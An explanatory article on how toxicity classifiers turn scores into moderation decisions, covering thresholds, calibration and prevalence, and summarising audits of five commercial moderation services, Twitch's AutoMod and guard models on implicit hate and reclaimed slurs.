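# When a toxicity classifier misses clear harm: moderation thresholds and the cases that test them

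## How a score becomes a decision, and how harmful text slips under the threshold

A toxicity classifier is a program that reads a text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be harmful. News sites, social networks and game companies use classifiers because they receive far more comments and messages than their staff could read. Chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Toxicity in the narrow sense means insults and abuse, but people in the field also use the word loosely for other things these classifiers score, such as hate speech, threats, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.

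The classifier gives each text a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a text. Flagging may mean removing the text, blocking it or sending it to a human reviewer. A harmful text that the system does not flag is called a miss, or false negative, and a harmless text that it flags is called a false flag, or false positive. After a bad miss, people tend to ask why the threshold was not lower. A lower threshold is sometimes better, but it also flags every other text that scores at or above it, including harmless ones, so whether it would have helped depends on which other texts scored about as low as the missed one.

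### What the score measures

Training starts with people reading texts. Civil Comments, a public collection of about 1.8 million comments from news sites, is a widely used example. Jigsaw, the Google unit that released the labels, showed comments to between 3 and 10 raters each, and some to many more, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. A comment's label is the fraction of its raters who called it toxic. If seven out of ten did, a model might predict a 70% chance that a given reader will find the comment toxic. During training, the model scores each comment, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to shrink the gap between the score and the label. After enough rounds, the model can score texts that nobody has labelled.

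Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, uses the same idea at a larger scale. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that its training set contains 38 million records labeled by human annotators, and that its main output is a single toxicity probability between 0 and 1. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the service, described an early version more loosely, saying that it scored a text by its similarity to comments people had called toxic.

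A score of this kind estimates how widely readers would agree that a text is toxic, not how bad the text is. A crude insult that every rater recognises can score 0.95, while a worse text, such as a veiled threat that half of them take for a joke, scores 0.5.

The score also depends on what the developer told the annotators to look for. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, and much of the work went into definitions. Hateful content, for instance, included threats against a group and derogatory stereotypes, but not neutral mentions of a group or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. Where the instructions were vague, annotators used their own judgement and labelled inconsistently, so the company held regular sessions to review borderline cases and then rewrote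 the instructions.

Guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a chatbot's input or output is unsafe, produce scores differently. A guard model answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" when only those two answers are considered. This score is not necessarily interchangeable with a rater fraction, even though both run from 0 to 1.

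### From a score to an action

Companies that supply toxicity scores often leave others to decide what to do with them. OpenAI tells developers that its interface can return moderation scores along with generated text, but that the model still generates normally. It advises them to review the results before showing the text to a user. Other software applies a threshold by default. The Coral Project's plug-in, described on its *talk plugin toxic comments* page, sends each reader comment to Perspective API and rejects it if the score exceeds 0.8, unless the site's owner sets another figure.

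*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists the usual research thresholds as 0.6 for Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, and 0.5 for a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. The 0.6 comes from an earlier study that used it for a different system, Perspective API. Because two classifiers can flag very different shares of the same texts at 0.6, the 2026 study also ran each classifier at a second threshold, chosen so that it flagged the same share of comments as the reference labels did.

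### A million messages

Suppose a service handles a million messages and 1% of them are harmful. That 1% is the prevalence, the share of all texts that are harmful. It means 10,000 harmful messages and 990,000 harmless ones. An invented classifier gives these results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful messages flagged | Misses | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
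| 0.8 | 60% | 0.1% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 990 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 6% | 9,200 | 800 | 59,400 | 13% |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. About six in seven flagged messages are harmful at a threshold of 0.8, compared with less than one in seven at 0.2.

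As the threshold is lowered, the number of false flags per additional catch rises steeply. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 2,000 more harmful messages and adds 8,910 false flags, or between four and five per catch. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 1,200 more and adds 49,500 false flags, or about 41 per catch. The last 800 harmful messages score below 0.2, along with 930,600 harmless ones, and the classifier is little help in finding them.

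A classifier can have high precision but very poor recall. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that one model reached 72.3% precision but only 6.1% recall on HateXplain, a research dataset of labelled posts. Someone who looked only at the flagged posts would have thought the model fairly reliable, but it missed about 94% of the harmful posts.

Each row of the table pairs a recall with a false-positive rate. Plotting those pairs for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Joining the three invented points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.95, yet at threshold 0.2, 87% of this classifier's flags are wrong. Both figures can be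 correct because the ROC-AUC does not depend on prevalence and averages over all thresholds, including many that no service would use.

### Where the threshold should be

If a service can say how bad each kind of error is, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that a text is harmful, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false flag, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the text alone costs $p \, c_{FN}$ on average, because the cost arises only if the text is harmful. Flagging it costs $(1-p) \, c_{FP}$ on average. Flagging is at least as good when

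$$(1-p) \, c_{FP} \le p \, c_{FN},$$

and gathering the terms in $p$ gives

$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general form of the rule, in which correct decisions can carry penalties too. If the penalty for a miss is nine times the penalty for a false flag, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The service should then flag any text with at least a 0.1 probability of being harmful, even if the text is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

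If blocking a harmless message is as bad as letting a harmful one through, the threshold should be 0.5. Standard learning methods use 0.5 implicitly, as Elkan points out, because their designers aim at accuracy, which counts both errors equally. A service that keeps that default should know that it has in effect decided the two errors are equally bad, even if that decision is right.

No formula determines how much weight each kind of error should get. The Alan Turing Institute's *Toxicity Detection* guide notes that stakeholders often disagree about the acceptable balance between over-censoring and missing harm. The balance also differs by type of harm. Missing a credible threat is worse than missing a rude remark, so one threshold for every category is hard to defend. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that if users weigh errors differently and have different base rates, a test at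 one fixed threshold informs only some of them. They reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most evaluations used a fixed threshold or covered only the top-ranked cases.

Many services can also ask a person to review the text. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) assigns a penalty of 5 to a miss, 1 to a false flag and 0.5 to human review. Without review, the threshold for removal would be 1/6, or about 0.167. With review, leaving the text alone has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of harm is below 0.1, and removing it has the lowest when the probability is above 0.5. Everything in between should go to a reviewer.

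### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

With a nine-to-one ratio, the rule gives a threshold of 0.1, but this conflicts with the results for the million messages. Counting each false flag as 1 and each miss as 9, the weighted error total is 36,990 at a threshold of 0.8, 27,900 at 0.5 and 66,600 at 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 would still be worse than 0.5 or 0.8, because false flags already contribute 59,400 at 0.2 and lowering the threshold cannot reduce them.

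The rule requires probabilities, but the invented scores are not probabilities. The classifier scored 10,910 messages between 0.5 and 0.8, of which 2,000 were harmful. That is 18%, when it would be 50% to 80% if the scores were probabilities. It scored another 50,700 messages between 0.2 and 0.5, of which 1,200, or 2.4%, were harmful. Applying the rule's 10% cutoff to these actual frequencies means flagging the upper group but not the lower one, which corresponds to the 0.5 threshold among the three options.

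A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 70% of the texts it scores 0.7 are harmful. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this error for nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average error was 14.4 percentage points for judging users' prompts and 11.4 for chatbots' responses. Several models put most of their predictions between 90% and 100% confidence, which leaves very little room to adjust their decisions by moving the threshold.

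The problem extends beyond those two-year-old models. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 Civil Comments texts. The model returns probabilities instead of text, and its sellers advertise its calibration. When it gave a probability of 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. It still ranked comments fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.79. A model can rank well and be badly calibrated because stretching or squeezing all the scores doesn't change their order.

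Bad calibration can be partly corrected. A developer can use labelled texts to fit a curve from raw scores to how often texts with those scores are labelled toxic, then apply the threshold to the corrected score. In Yadav's test, this cut the calibration error on a natural sample of comments from 0.33 to 0.13, and a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a real frequency of about 0.24. For classifiers that rank well but give extreme probabilities, Elkan suggests a simpler method, finding by experiment the raw score that has the same effect as the desired threshold.

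A classifier's scores can be well calibrated on average but misleading for some kinds of comments. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) starts from the fact that classifiers learn to treat mentions of protected groups as a sign of toxicity, because hate speech often mentions them. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity for most comments but a 40% chance for comments that mention a particular religion, using the same threshold for both holds them to different standards.

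### What rarity does to a score

Inflated scores often come from the make-up of the training set. Harmful texts are so rare that a random sample contains too few to learn from. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about four examples of the first and fewer than two of the second. They therefore also labelled prompts to which an earlier model had given high or uncertain scores. Any such method produces a training set with a far higher share of harmful text than real traffic.

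Suppose a developer trains and calibrates a classifier on a set that is half harmful. Among texts that score 0.9 there, nine are harmful for every harmless one. Now move to a service where 1% of texts are harmful, so that harmless texts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If the texts of each kind look the same as before and only the mix has changed, the ratio at that score goes from 9 to 1 to 9 to 99. The true probability is 9/108, about 8%. In general, with a score $s$ and a real prevalence $q$, it is

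$$\frac{sq}{sq + (1-s)(1-q)}.$$

This is a special case of a theorem in Elkan's paper, and it can reverse a decision. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag, the service should flag text when the true probability of harm is at least 0.1. On the half-harmful scale, that is a score of about 0.92, so the text that scored 0.9 should stay up. Using 0.1 directly as the score threshold would send reviewers an overwhelming number of harmless messages.

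*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) relies on the formula's two conditions, which are that the prevalence in the original data is known and that the texts within each class do not change. Outsiders often don't know the original prevalence. The second condition is doubtful in moderation, because the harmless texts in a training set may be blander than the harmless texts people post. Medicine has a similar problem. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) observes that developers intentionally train many medical scores on more balanced groups than the ones clinicians will meet.

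*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that classifiers can perform much worse on real traffic than on test sets. Annotators labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hate speech. The researchers measured publicly available classifiers by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Average precision was 87.2% on a suite of purpose-written test sentences, 40% on the usual academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

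Rarity explains part of that drop, and the rest comes from the texts themselves. About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, and the academic datasets focused on different target groups from those Twitter users most often attacked. Moderators who reviewed the top-scoring 1% of tweets would have found only 20% to 40% of the hate in most of the languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have had to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English meant 5.1 million a day. Platforms also have private models and user reports, and classifiers have improved since 2024, so a large service may do better today. Hate would still be rare, though, and that rarity adds to the reviewers' workload.

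### How accuracy hides misses

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the figure most likely to appear in a headline and the least useful here. In the million-message example, a system that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate, higher than the 98.8% for the invented classifier at threshold 0.5, which catches 8,000 harmful messages. Markov and colleagues noted the same problem when they audited their annotators, writing that accuracy can be "arbitrarily high" when nearly everything is harmless.

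In *Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026), Dhara and Sheth trained a RoBERTa classifier on 20,000 Civil Comments texts and tested it on 4,000 others, counting a comment as toxic if its toxicity label was 0.5 or more. The classifier reached 94% accuracy and a ROC-AUC of 0.94, but it missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments (38%) and wrongly flagged 118 of the 3,684 non-toxic ones. A system that flagged nothing would have been 92% accurate.

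The classifier wrongly flagged 118 comments, or 3% of the non-toxic ones, and missed 120, or 38% of the toxic ones. Dhara and Sheth take the near-equal counts as a sign that the model leans neither towards over-flagging nor towards missing harm. That reading is too kind, because the test set had almost twelve times as many non-toxic comments as toxic ones. The precision of 62% also depends on the share of toxic comments in the test set, which was 8%. If the share were 1%, with the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 16%.

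The missed comments tended to be indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. When the researchers used software that estimates how much each word contributed to the score, they found only weak and scattered contributions. This makes it doubtful that all 120 scored so close to the threshold that lowering it slightly would have caught them. The four counts don't show whether they did, because they record only whether each comment scored above or below the threshold, not by how much.

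### Four kinds of miss

To tell why moderation missed a harmful text, one has to know not only its score but also how harmless texts scored, what the developer built the classifier to detect, and what rule the service applied to the score.

A threshold miss is one that a lower threshold would catch without too many false flags. For example, a game company might block chat messages that score 0.9 or higher. One player tells another that everybody would be happier if she disappeared, and the message scores 0.84. Staff read a sample of messages scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 and find that most of them are abusive too, so the company can lower the threshold to 0.8 without blocking too many harmless messages. A company more concerned about false flags might look at the same sample and keep its threshold at 0.9.

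In a ranking miss, the harmful text scores no higher than much harmless text, so no usable threshold catches it. For example, under a news story about an immigrant family moving into a street, someone advises the neighbours to start counting their spoons. The comment relies on the stereotype that immigrants steal, but it contains no hostile word. It scores 0.04, and so do thousands of harmless comments about cutlery, recipes and house moves. A threshold low enough to catch it would flag most comments on the site. Recalibration and the correction for prevalence do not help, because they change what the scores mean without ranking this comment above the harmless ones. Only a classifier that uses different information, or a human reader, could do that.

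A scope miss occurs when a classifier was not built to score the kind of harm a text contains. For example, a polite message invites a pensioner to move his savings into an investment that does not exist. A classifier for insults, threats and hate gives it 0.01 in every category, which is correct by the classifier's own definitions. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which harms a classifier covers, particularly when the product has a general name such as "safety filter". *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose language models did, but that such guards can miss more when the harm falls outside the categories in their documentation.

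The remaining kind of miss, the action-rule miss, can happen even when the classifier works perfectly. The score distinguishes the harmful text from harmless text, but the rule for acting on scores doesn't trigger any action. Suppose a forum hides comments that score above 0.9, but only after a reader has reported them. Late one night, a user posts a threat against a named person. It scores 0.97, but nobody reports it, so it is still visible in the morning. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would have changed nothing, because the comment already scored above 0.9.

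## Hate speech without slurs: five commercial services and Twitch's AutoMod

The advice to count the spoons is an invented comment, but people post similar remarks. Researchers call such text implicit hate. It conveys a hateful meaning through stereotype, irony or coded reference, without a slur or threat. A reader who knows the stereotype sees the insult at once, but a classifier trained mostly on open abuse may give the text a low score. In 2025 two research teams published audits that measured how often this happens in working products. One team tested five moderation services that companies offer to website owners and developers. The other tested the chat filter on Twitch, a live-streaming site where viewers type messages alongside the video. Both teams also counted false flags, many of them on harmless texts that contained a sensitive word.

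### Five services and four datasets

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Perspective API. They could not look inside the models, so they submitted texts that people had already labelled and compared the scores with the labels. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They ran the main comparison twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

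The texts came from four research datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse and ordinary remarks. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, or SBIC, contains social media posts that annotators marked for offensiveness and for the stereotypes they imply. ToxiGen contains sentences about minority groups, generated by the language model GPT-3. Many of them are hateful but use no hostile words. The team used a part of ToxiGen that human reviewers had checked, and aimed for test sets that were half hateful and half harmless.

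Each service returns one score per category. OpenAI's categories include hate, harassment and violence, while Google's include religion, politics and health alongside insults. Hartmann and colleagues picked the categories that best matched each dataset's labels and used the highest of those scores. This can only add flags, so it favours catching hate. The paper gives only one threshold, 0.5, in its analysis of individual words, so the error rates below presumably use it too. In each cell, the first number is the share of hateful texts that the service missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts that it flagged.

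| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 54% / 6% |
| Perspective API | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

The miss rate given here for OpenAI on ToxiGen differs from the published 33.2%. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 5.6% and an accuracy of 70.3%, which means an overall error rate of 29.7%. Because half the set is hateful, the overall error rate is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, so the miss rate should be about 54%. The other four services' ToxiGen figures are consistent under the same check.

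Amazon missed 8% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and 52% of those in ToxiGen. Perspective API missed 21% and 75%. Google missed few hateful texts on the explicit datasets, but only because it flagged most texts, whether hateful or not. On HateXplain, it flagged 96% of the hateful posts and 77% of the harmless ones. Perspective API did well on Civil Comments partly because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset. Jigsaw reports ROC-AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data. The audit found 0.97 on Civil Comments, but 0.83 on ToxiGen, 0.74 on SBIC and 0.70 on HateXplain.

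A lower threshold would have caught many of the hateful sentences that Perspective API missed in ToxiGen. The service caught only a quarter of the hateful sentences there, but its ROC-AUC was 0.83, so many of those it missed must have scored higher than most of the harmless sentences. If both sets of scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a threshold low enough to flag 10% of the harmless sentences would have caught about 56% of the hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues also suspect the thresholds, because ROC-AUC tended to be higher than accuracy.

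In a million messages of which 1% are hateful, that change would catch about 3,100 more hateful messages and add about 87,000 false flags, or 28 per additional catch. A general website would probably see fewer false flags per catch, because ToxiGen's harmless sentences are about minority groups and most harmless messages are not. A forum about immigration or religion might come close to 28.

A lower threshold would have helped Microsoft's service much less. Its ROC-AUC on ToxiGen was only 0.67, and it already flagged 16% of the harmless sentences while catching 36% of the hateful ones. Most of its misses there seem to come from scoring hateful sentences too low relative to harmless ones.

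### Which groups and which words

Results also varied with the group the text was about. Hartmann and colleagues compared eight groups using a version of ROC-AUC in which half the texts concern one group and the other half are a random draw from the whole dataset. The services did best on texts about women. On ToxiGen, Microsoft scored 0.49 for LGBTQIA+ people, which is no better than chance, so no threshold would have helped much. Google scored 0.49 for Jewish people and 0.41 for disabled people, so harmless texts outscored hateful ones more often than not. OpenAI scored between 0.82 and 0.93 for all eight groups.

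The paper gives only a few miss and false-flag rates for individual groups. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of which were hateful. Most services often missed hate against disabled people, and hate against Asian and Latino people also tended to be missed, especially by Microsoft. According to the abstract, missed implicit hate affects LGBTQIA+ people most, which does not quite match these results. Each group has between 202 and 882 ToxiGen sentences, so the exact order of the groups is less certain than the existence of gaps between them.

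The team swapped a single word in each sentence and rescored it to see whether naming a group was enough to change the score. They used 34 words for minority groups, each with a majority counterpart, in 25,738 sentence pairs built from templates and 9,190 based on HateXplain posts. "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The largest gap the paper reports was for sentences containing the word "gay", which scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. Words for Latino people tended to lower the score, and the researchers suspect that training data contain too little hate against that group. The swaps changed the scores from OpenAI's service least.

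The team also used SHAP to find which words contributed to the errors. SHAP estimates each word's contribution to a score by masking words and scoring the text again. Names of groups contributed heavily to false flags. On ToxiGen, pleasant words such as "lucky" and "brave" contributed to misses, as one would expect of a classifier that responds to the tone of words rather than the meaning of the sentence.

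Two of the researchers read 928 false flags and 1,086 misses and assigned each a cause. Depending on the service, they attributed 19% to 28% of the misses to implicit hate and another 8% to 15% to an unfamiliar way of referring to the target group. Among the false flags, 6% to 27% were neutral sentences that mentioned a group, and another 6% to 9% were counter-speech (replies that challenge hate and often quote it). Perspective API had performed poorly on counter-speech in HateCheck, an earlier test suite.

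This reading also checks the dataset labels, which the audit uses as a proxy for human judgement. The two researchers thought that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful, and they were unsure whether another 12% to 18% were hateful or what had caused the miss. A measured miss rate of 54% could therefore be several points too high, but correcting for this would not close the gap between explicit and implicit hate.

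### Why implicit hate scores low

A toy classifier can show the mechanism. Suppose it starts every text at −3, adds 1 if the text names a minority group and adds 5 if it contains a slur. It then turns the total, $z$, into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The classifier gives a remark about the weather a score of 0.05. It gives a sentence that names a group 0.12, whether the sentence wishes the group a happy holiday or hints that its members are thieves. If a slur replaces the group's name, the score is 0.88, even when the writer belongs to the group and is greeting a friend. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches attacks that use the slur, but it also flags the friendly greeting and misses every insinuation. A threshold low enough to catch the insinuations would flag every sentence that names the group.

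Real classifiers combine words in much more complicated ways, and they can learn that a word means different things in different sentences, but only if their training examples require it. If most of the hateful examples contain slurs or swear words, a model that reacts to those words already gets most of the labels right, and further training does little to change it.

Group names can become a signal in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues report that 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing one of the audit's neutral identity words had a hate label. For words referring to Muslims, the figure was 97%. A group's name therefore predicts hate well in data like these, but very poorly on an ordinary website.

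Implicit hate, such as the comment about spoons, may contain only harmless words. Some raters will miss the hateful meaning, which lowers the training label and therefore the score the model learns to give.

The way developers find training examples can make this problem worse. For instance, OpenAI's method of selecting texts that an earlier model gave high or uncertain scores will find few examples of the hate that model confidently scored as harmless.

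Researchers have known about implicit hate for years, but many studies still address it only partly. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, of which only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate.

### AutoMod at its strictest setting

Twitch's filter, AutoMod, holds suspicious chat messages until a moderator approves or rejects them. A message flagged by mistake may therefore only be delayed, but in a fast-moving chat a late message is often no longer relevant. Over 80% of Twitch channels use AutoMod, according to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*. Streamers pick one of five levels for each kind of content, from no filtering to maximum filtering, and do not see scores or set a numerical threshold. Four filters deal with discrimination: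 one for disability, one for misogyny, one for race, ethnicity and religion, and one for sex, sexuality and gender.

For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up streams that only they could see and sent more than 107,000 comments through the chat. One program posted the messages, another recorded which ones appeared, and a third collected Twitch's notices about the messages AutoMod held. The experiments ran in December 2024 and January 2025.

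The comments came from SBIC, ToxiGen and two further datasets. The Implicit Hate Corpus contains about 6,000 implicitly hateful posts by members of hate communities and their followers on Twitter, and the team added as many harmless posts. DynaHate consists of texts that trained annotators wrote specifically to fool hate-speech classifiers. With all four discrimination filters at maximum, the results were as follows:

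| Dataset | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages overall, but that figure overstates its ability to detect hate. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, about three quarters of the hateful messages it flagged came from DynaHate, where it flagged 41% of hateful and harmless messages alike, no better than chance. On ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus together, it flagged 6.8% of the hateful messages.

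The errors suggest that AutoMod was reacting to profanity. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to look for swear words and found none in 89.8% of the missed messages. About 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod flagged did contain profanity.

They then took 110 SBIC posts that AutoMod had missed, checked that each was offensive but free of slurs, and replaced the name of the group with a slur for it. Twitch blocked all 110. Because the researchers chose only posts that AutoMod had missed, the change from none blocked to all blocked is partly a result of that choice, and the test does not show that AutoMod reacts only to slurs. It does show that a slur was enough to get these posts blocked when the stereotype was not.

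### What the strictest level adds

A streamer can only respond by turning the filter up, which barely helps with implicit hate. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, AutoMod caught 5.31% of the hateful posts at its loosest active level and 6.31%, 6.40% and 6.42% at the three stricter levels. Of roughly 6,000 posts, the strictest level caught about 67 more than the loosest active level and still missed about 5,600.

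Turning the filter up also makes it flag more harmless speech. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when people clearly use them in an empowering way or as endearments. To test this, Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write supportive or educational sentences around them, such as a statement that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at the middle level and 98.5% at maximum. The paper's abstract gives 89.5% as the upper limit, but that is the middle-level figure. Going from the middle level to maximum raised false flags on these sentences by nine percentage points and recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus by about a tenth of a point.

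Twitch does not publish AutoMod's scores, so the levels may not be thresholds on a single score. If they are, nearly all of the supportive sentences scored above the threshold at maximum, and about 94% of the implicitly hateful posts scored below it. That threshold may be fairly high, and a lower one could catch more hate, but it would still flag nearly all of the supportive sentences. This is strong evidence of ranking misses, though the supportive sentences are deliberately difficult cases and ordinary chat might be easier to separate.

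Other software found much of this hate. The team gave seven open language models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge 10,000 texts, half of them hateful. The models caught 72% to 86% of the hateful texts, compared with 24% for AutoMod. The published results imply that the models also flagged roughly 19% to 37% of the harmless texts, which would be far too many for a busy chat. Those models are now about two years old, though, and better ones exist. A text that one classifier ranks among harmless messages may rank much higher with another, so whether a text is a "ranking miss" depends on the classifier as well as the text.

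AutoMod also seems to evaluate each message separately. When the researchers sent 100 hateful messages, it blocked 35, and when they mixed in 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35. This is a weak test of context because the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones. A better test would use real conversations in which an earlier message makes a later one hateful.

### From benchmark text to live chat

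Neither audit measured how much hate gets through on a real website. The 22% figure averages four datasets of different sizes, so a different mix would change it. If most hate on Twitch contains slurs, AutoMod catches more than 22% of it. Live chat also has many short messages, in-jokes and references to what is happening on screen, which the benchmarks mostly lack. Hate is much rarer in real traffic than in these datasets, which lowers precision, as it did on Tonneau and colleagues' random tweets.

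The labels in the Twitch audit are imperfect too. Each SBIC post has an offensiveness score from 0 to 1, averaged over its annotators, and Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if it scored 1, meaning every annotator had called it offensive. The 19% recall therefore applies to the most blatant posts, and recall fell further when the team included less clear-cut ones. The cutoff also inflates the number of false flags, because posts that most but not all annotators found offensive counted as harmless.

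From ToxiGen, the Twitch team selected hateful sentences that a RoBERTa classifier had scored at 0.8 or more and harmless ones scored at 0.2 or less. The 7% recall on that dataset therefore partly measures disagreement between two classifiers. The Implicit Hate Corpus avoids this problem because people labeled it, and recall there was about the same.

Twitch blocked some messages before they reached AutoMod. Most of them contained slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch runs a site-wide blocklist before the channel's own filter. This pre-filtering matters most for hate about sex, sexuality and gender, where recall was 17.5% and the paper reports that 54.8% was pre-filtered. The recall figures appear to include pre-filtered messages, so the 54.8% is most likely a share of the messages caught. In that case, the blocklist rather than AutoMod caught more than half of those messages.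 Pre-filtering makes almost no difference for implicit hate, because Twitch blocked only 0.18% of the hateful posts in the Implicit Hate Corpus when AutoMod was off.

Shukla and colleagues sent their findings to Twitch before publication, but their paper records no reply. *Lost in Moderation* also records no reply from the five companies it covers. It quotes Google's documentation, which warns customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." Of the five services, only Perspective API came with real guidance on choosing a threshold. OpenAI told developers to choose carefully but didn't explain how.

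All of these services may have changed since the audits. The OpenAI model that Hartmann and colleagues list dates from March 2023, and OpenAI has since released a newer one. Perspective API is being phased out, and websites that relied on it are looking for replacements.

### Reclaimed slurs in 2026

People sometimes use slurs for their own group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclamation. It is the reverse of implicit hate, since the word is hostile but the meaning is not, and a classifier that relies on words will get both wrong. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether possible successors to Perspective API can tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones.

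Their test set has 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five annotators from the community concerned judged each post, and by majority vote they considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts. The researchers tested four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's newer moderation model, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3) and four general-purpose language models, with Perspective API as a baseline. For systems that gave a score, they set a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective API and 0.5 for ShieldGemma.

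No system agreed reliably with the annotators. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and got values between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs. For the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly every system did worse than chance. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, both after the researchers had added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

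A different threshold would not have solved this, because OpenAI's moderation model gave many reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment and many derogatory posts scores near zero, especially for one of the slurs. A higher threshold would flag fewer reclaimed posts but miss more derogatory ones.

Something similar happened when the researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language does not break the rules. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it flagged fewer reclaimed posts. But Chance and Chang conclude that it was no better at telling the two uses apart and more likely to miss real abuse.

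These results come from a small set of posts. The guard models and general-purpose models date from around 2024, and the strongest current models might do better. WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The annotators also had an advantage, because they were asked to suppose that the writer belonged to the group. Even a very good filter often cannot determine this from the text alone, and the same sentence can be a greeting from one person and an attack from another. Chance and Chang suggest human review for posts whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

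## One threshold for readers who disagree: Instagram and Perspective API against human raters

The audits of the five services and of AutoMod counted every mismatch with a dataset's labels as an error. Those labels came from people, who often disagree about what is toxic. Whether a filter has missed a "clearly harmful" text therefore depends on whose judgment counts and how many others share it.

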